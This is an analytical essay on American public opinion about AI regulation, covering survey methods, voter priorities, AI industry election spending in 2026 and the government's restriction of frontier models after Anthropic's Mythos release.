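These are strong arguments for taking the public's aims seriously, but the argument from averages is weaker because people without an opinion don't answer at random. In the German experiment, they favoured the Environmental Court by four to one. If the bill in the example had an appealing name and 75% of those without a view supported it, total support would be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 75%, or 64.5%. A majority would seem to want a bill that most people with a firm view oppose. Support could also stay at that level for years, since the next sample would like the name too. Steady support for labelling deepfakes is more convincing, because the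 proposal is simple enough to understand from the question.

Aims can also depend on facts. Gilens (2005), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used surveys and randomised experiments to show that many Americans would hold different political views if they knew specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went on foreign aid. Measures of general political knowledge didn't capture this effect, so even well-informed people can lack a fact that would change their view. On AI liability, for example, someone who wrongly thinks that people harmed by a chatbot can't sue under existing law may support a new law they would otherwise consider unnecessary.

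Opinions about goals therefore deserve much more weight than opinions about particular bills or executives. In the Generation Lab poll of young adults, only 8% thought AI should go unregulated, but 40% wanted the federal government to write the rules and 36% preferred an independent expert body. Legislators can safely conclude that this group wants rules. The poll can't settle who should write them, because the four-point gap is too small and the choice depends on details that few respondents can have considered.

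### Asking people after they have learned more

To learn what people would think if they knew more, researchers can inform them and ask again. The cheapest way is to put the information in the questionnaire. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) described both benefits of AI and concerns about it before asking about policy. One concern was that criminals or terrorists could use AI to take down energy grids. Information like this gives everyone something to base an answer on, but respondents have only a few minutes to think about it, and an example as vivid as the energy grid one may influence them more than a dry one would.

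A deliberative poll gives respondents more time and a chance to ask questions. Researchers survey a sample of the public, provide balanced briefing materials, and bring the participants together to talk in small groups and question experts. Then they repeat the survey. In November 2025, Stanford used this method with 503 people in the United States and India, who discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf.

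A month earlier, Stanford researchers had held a deliberative poll on the proposals in the Colorado act. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, compared with control groups of 273 and 67 people respectively. Participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, along with consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use AI. The Lab's summary does not give the size of any change in opinion, which is left to the full report.

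The control groups matter because opinions can change for reasons other than the deliberation, such as a news story between the two surveys. If support for a rule rose by 12 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group, only 8 of those 12 points could be due to the deliberation.

Small changes are hard to detect in samples this size. If the researchers compared only the final answers, chance could produce a gap of up to 9 points between the national groups and up to 18 points between the Colorado groups, before any weighting. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more precise, but a shift of a few points among 52 Coloradans would still be weak evidence of a real change.

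Even a large shift wouldn't prove that the new opinion is better. Participants may have moved towards the most confident speaker in their group, or towards whatever the briefing emphasised. It helps if people on both sides approve the materials beforehand, as AIPI and its critic did with their poll questions. After spending hours on the subject, participants also no longer resemble the public. Their conclusions are better evidence of what better-informed people would want than of what voters want now, and a legislator who acts on them may still have to persuade everyone else.

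## What low public priority means for AI regulation

People who want stricter rules for AI often worry that they won't get them while so few voters treat AI as a priority. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Voters rank AI far below other issues.
2. Politicians act on the issues that voters rank high.
3. So public opinion won't produce policy on AI risk unless more voters make AI a priority.

The evidence for the low ranking is strong, since only 1% or 2% of Americans choose AI when they can pick a single issue. The claim about politicians is weaker, because governments in the United States took several far-reaching steps on AI in 2025 and 2026 while AI ranked this low. The conclusion also applies only to policy driven by public opinion. Officials, experts and companies may still produce plenty.

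### Support for regulation

AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. According to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

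Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on 5 October. Of those voters, 57% said the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. In a spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities in both parties also thought the government had done too little.

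| Opinion | Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 80% | 61% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March | 77% | 53% |
| Support limits on building data centres | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 69% | 43% |

Agreement is 19 to 26 points higher among Democrats than Republicans in every row, but most Republicans agree with everything except limits on data centres. AP-NORC found hardly any difference between the parties on the broadest aims, which are keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

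Voters also call regulation urgent when pollsters ask about it directly. In a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that 81% want the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan "for AI regulation and job protection". That question is less useful, because someone who cares only about jobs would also say yes.

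None of these questions made people choose between AI and other issues. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 60% said the same of illegal immigration. But in Pew's July survey, more people named immigration than AI as the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss.

A politician who votes for AI regulation therefore takes little risk with voters of either party but can expect little reward, since most voters will approve and hardly any will choose a candidate because of it.

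### How congressional staff read voters

Politicians act on what they think voters want, and they rely on their staff to tell them. In April 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of the staff surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, 74% the economy and 37% healthcare. AI and data centres were chosen by 6%, with almost no difference between Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staff.

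The 6% is the share of staff who named AI as one of voters' top three issues, not their estimate of how many voters care about it. Staff were all guessing the same national ranking, so if they had all followed the polls closely, nearly all would have picked the same three issues. In Puck's July poll, 4% of likely voters chose AI as one of the country's two biggest issues, so the 94% of staff who left it out were right.

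However, staff can misjudge voters. Only 5% of staff picked voting rights and protecting democracy, but about three in ten voters put the state of democracy first on election day. Those voters may have chosen from a shorter list. Staff may not have underrated data centres as much as the 6% figure suggests, because some of the 14% who picked energy were probably thinking of how data centres affect electricity bills.

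A staff member could also know that AI ranks low but not know that 61% of Republican voters want stricter regulation. If many staff members don't know this, advocates could make some progress by telling them, without changing any voter's mind.

### Quiet politics

Work by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper suggests that companies benefit when voters pay little attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but few voters follow the rules. Culpepper argues that organised managers mostly got the rules they wanted because they were better at lobbying than anyone else and legislators deferred to their expertise. He calls this quiet politics. Once an issue becomes prominent,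 politicians can win votes by standing up to business, and managers lose much of this advantage.

AI regulation resembles takeover rules in some ways. Few voters rank it as a high priority, and the companies know far more about their models than legislators do. But AI companies disagree about regulation, so a win for one can be a loss for another. If Culpepper is right, the main danger of low public priority is that the best-organised companies will write the rules, not that nobody will.

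### Election spending in 2026

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who was elected to Congress, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). They spent most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

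The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Both sides accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, but they differ most on whether federal rules should override state ones, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman.

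The table shows some of the races in which AI groups spent money. Most of the figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and the New York figures come from Stan.

| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores by Leading the Future, about $15 million for him by Public First | Bores lost |
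| South Carolina, Senate | About $4 million for Darline Graham (Republican), mostly by Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary by Public First | Marques lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) by Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
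| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary by Leading the Future, then $612,000 against her by Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) by Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary by Public First | Ricketts won in November |

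Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million. By either figure, it was the most the AI industry spent on any competitive November race. The winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

The simplest explanation for the Republican losses in the table is that 2026 was a bad year for the party, not that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Six of the seven Republicans lost in November, including Evans, whom an AI group opposed, and Marques, whom the network favouring stricter rules supported. Although *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win, the results would probably have been much the same if AI groups had spent nothing.

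Win rates are even less informative. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* reports that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Most of the $74.7 million they spent on the losing side was crypto money for one Senate race in Ohio, which cost that industry more than $64 million. A later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), reports that the main crypto network spread small sums among candidates who were certain to win, which let it claim success in 86 of 93 races. Leading the Future similarly spent most of its $10 million for the general election on safe seats.

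The New York primary is a better test, because all the candidates were Democrats. It also accounted for more than a quarter of all AI spending on congressional races. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most advanced AI models. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, but Bores still finished second. Leading the Future got rid of an opponent, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network can have got what it paid for. In Utah, a Republican state legislator, Doug Fiefia, won a state Senate race after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). His win shows that a candidate can survive such a fight, though one race isn't enough to show that the fight helped him.

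These results do little to refute Culpepper, who thinks business gets its way much more through lobbying and expertise than through campaign donations. Some of the spending even looks like a form of quiet politics. Before the March primary in Texas, an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Gober won the nomination. If he is elected and is grateful for the help, Leading the Future will have gained influence over AI policy without voters considering the subject.

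Such influence would show only in how members of Congress vote from 2027. The donors seem disappointed so far. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Policy made while AI ranked low

Congress had passed no broad law on AI by October, although most voters in both parties wanted stricter rules. This gives some support to the idea that politicians act only on issues that voters rank high. President Trump opposed slowing AI down even though 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of the technology. A month before the election, he announced that several large developers had agreed to follow safety principles, but the agreement set no consequences for breaking them. That is roughly what one would expect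 from a politician who knows that people are worried about AI but doubts that they will vote on it. Governors of both parties did change their positions on data centres, which drew louder opposition.

But Congress is also slow to act on issues that voters rank high, so its inaction on AI may have other causes. California and New York, meanwhile, have both passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In September 2025, when hardly any voters called AI their top issue, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier.

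These laws also fit poorly with Culpepper's account. The investors behind Leading the Future want Congress to override state AI laws. They had money, expertise, an inattentive public and a White House that campaigned against state regulation. By the election, Congress had still not overridden the state laws, although members of both parties had drafted a bill that would temporarily override some of them.

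The federal government's most forceful AI measures began after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes most of the events that followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | The White House cancels the signing of an executive order on AI |
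| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order, with a "voluntary framework" for testing frontier models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access to them |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, at the government's request |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
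| Early August | The administration reportedly completes the framework but doesn't publish it |

The cancelled signing is the clearest example of quiet politics here. Companies got a weaker rule through private conversations on a subject few voters were following. The White House had already invited technology executives to the ceremony. According to Lawfare, it cancelled the event hours beforehand, after phone calls from tech leaders and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. The draft would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release, and the version Trump signed shortened this period.

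The signed order was mild. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to burden it with regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to protect government computer systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security. The order also explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from a new or existing law, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him.

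Ten days later, the administration instead used an existing power, export controls. These normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, but this time Americans lost access to the models too. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concludes that the government now in effect runs a licensing system, because companies have seen what can happen if they release a model without its approval. He returns to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare on how much remains unknown about the unpublished framework. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that is generally much friendlier to the technology industry, had already reached the same conclusion in June.

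The effect on OpenAI can fairly be called "licensing", since the company delayed a broad release until the government agreed. But a normal licensing system has published standards, and a company that fails them can usually appeal. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to make the administration disclose the framework. The government may have singled out Anthropic because of their dispute over military uses of Claude, but that can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and also had to limit its release.

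Politicians also act on issues that voters don't rank high. The government took two of the world's most advanced AI models off the market because a model could hack, and nobody has suggested that it did so to please voters. Still, public opinion didn't produce the policy and had little influence on its content. The policy is a secret framework that depends on one administration, not a law that Congress debated, and the next president could drop the framework without telling anyone.

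### Strategies for AI risk policy

Raising public awareness is the most direct way to make AI a higher priority. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to convince general readers that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once worked mainly on technical research. Political figures as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a right-wing ally of Trump, also publicly call for federal action on AI.

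The main weakness of trying to persuade more people that AI is dangerous is that many already worry about it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that in September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Yet in The Argument's poll, of the people who thought extinction was likely, nine in ten left AI out of their top two issues. More persuasion may therefore raise concern without making AI a higher priority. A campaign would probably do better to connect AI to a particular vote, as the local ballot measures on data centres did. Even then, voters might oppose the nearest data centre and ignore what the models inside it can do.

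Advocates can also link AI risk to problems that voters already care about, such as jobs and child safety. Conner recommends something similar. He wants Congress to regulate frontier models, address job losses and ban the most harmful uses of AI, because he thinks rules for frontier models alone won't be enough to reduce public distrust. Polls support this approach, since people care about protecting workers as much as about keeping AI under human control, and far more of them see jobs as a high priority than see AI as one.

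But a law that protects jobs or children, such as one that funds retraining or sets age limits for chatbots, may do nothing about a model that can hack or escape control. Leading the Future already supports protecting children online, so the industry could accept such a law, and politicians could then tell voters that they had dealt with AI. The strategy works only if the popular measures and the rules for frontier models are in the same bill and the frontier rules are not negotiated away.

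Working through experts and officials avoids the need for public attention. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the Trump administration had dismissed the risks, so it had not prepared and had hired none of the experts it needed. It ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models, he said, as reported by PYMNTS. If he is right, a few dozen knowledgeable officials could have done more for AI policy in June than a few million more worried voters. A small number of people in the executive branch made that month's decisions, which supports his view.

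However, companies are best at lobbying in private, as the calls before the cancelled signing showed. Experts who want stricter rules have fewer staff and less money, and many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies. A new administration can also dismiss the officials and reverse their decisions, and few voters would notice. Public support could protect such policies only if someone got the reversal into the news.

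One way to plan for a rise in public concern about AI is to prepare laws for a crisis in advance. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that voluntary reporting by companies has not been enough. He wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and a government able to respond, all "in place before the next major incident". Conner similarly wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the president. He sees two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

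The reaction to Mythos is good evidence for writing laws in advance. Officials suddenly had a reason to act but no law written for the purpose, so they used one designed for exports. Under Conner's law, they could have restricted the same models for the same reasons, but they would have had to explain their decision to a judge.

To pass such a law before a crisis, advocates would have to get it through Congress while AI still ranks low among public priorities, which is the difficulty the strategy is meant to avoid. They can get around this by drafting a bill, finding sponsors in both parties and waiting for a crisis. But then the powers would come only after the first disaster, and Congress might drop the safeguards in its hurry to pass the bill. A bill written for hacking may also be of little use if the crisis is a wave of layoffs.
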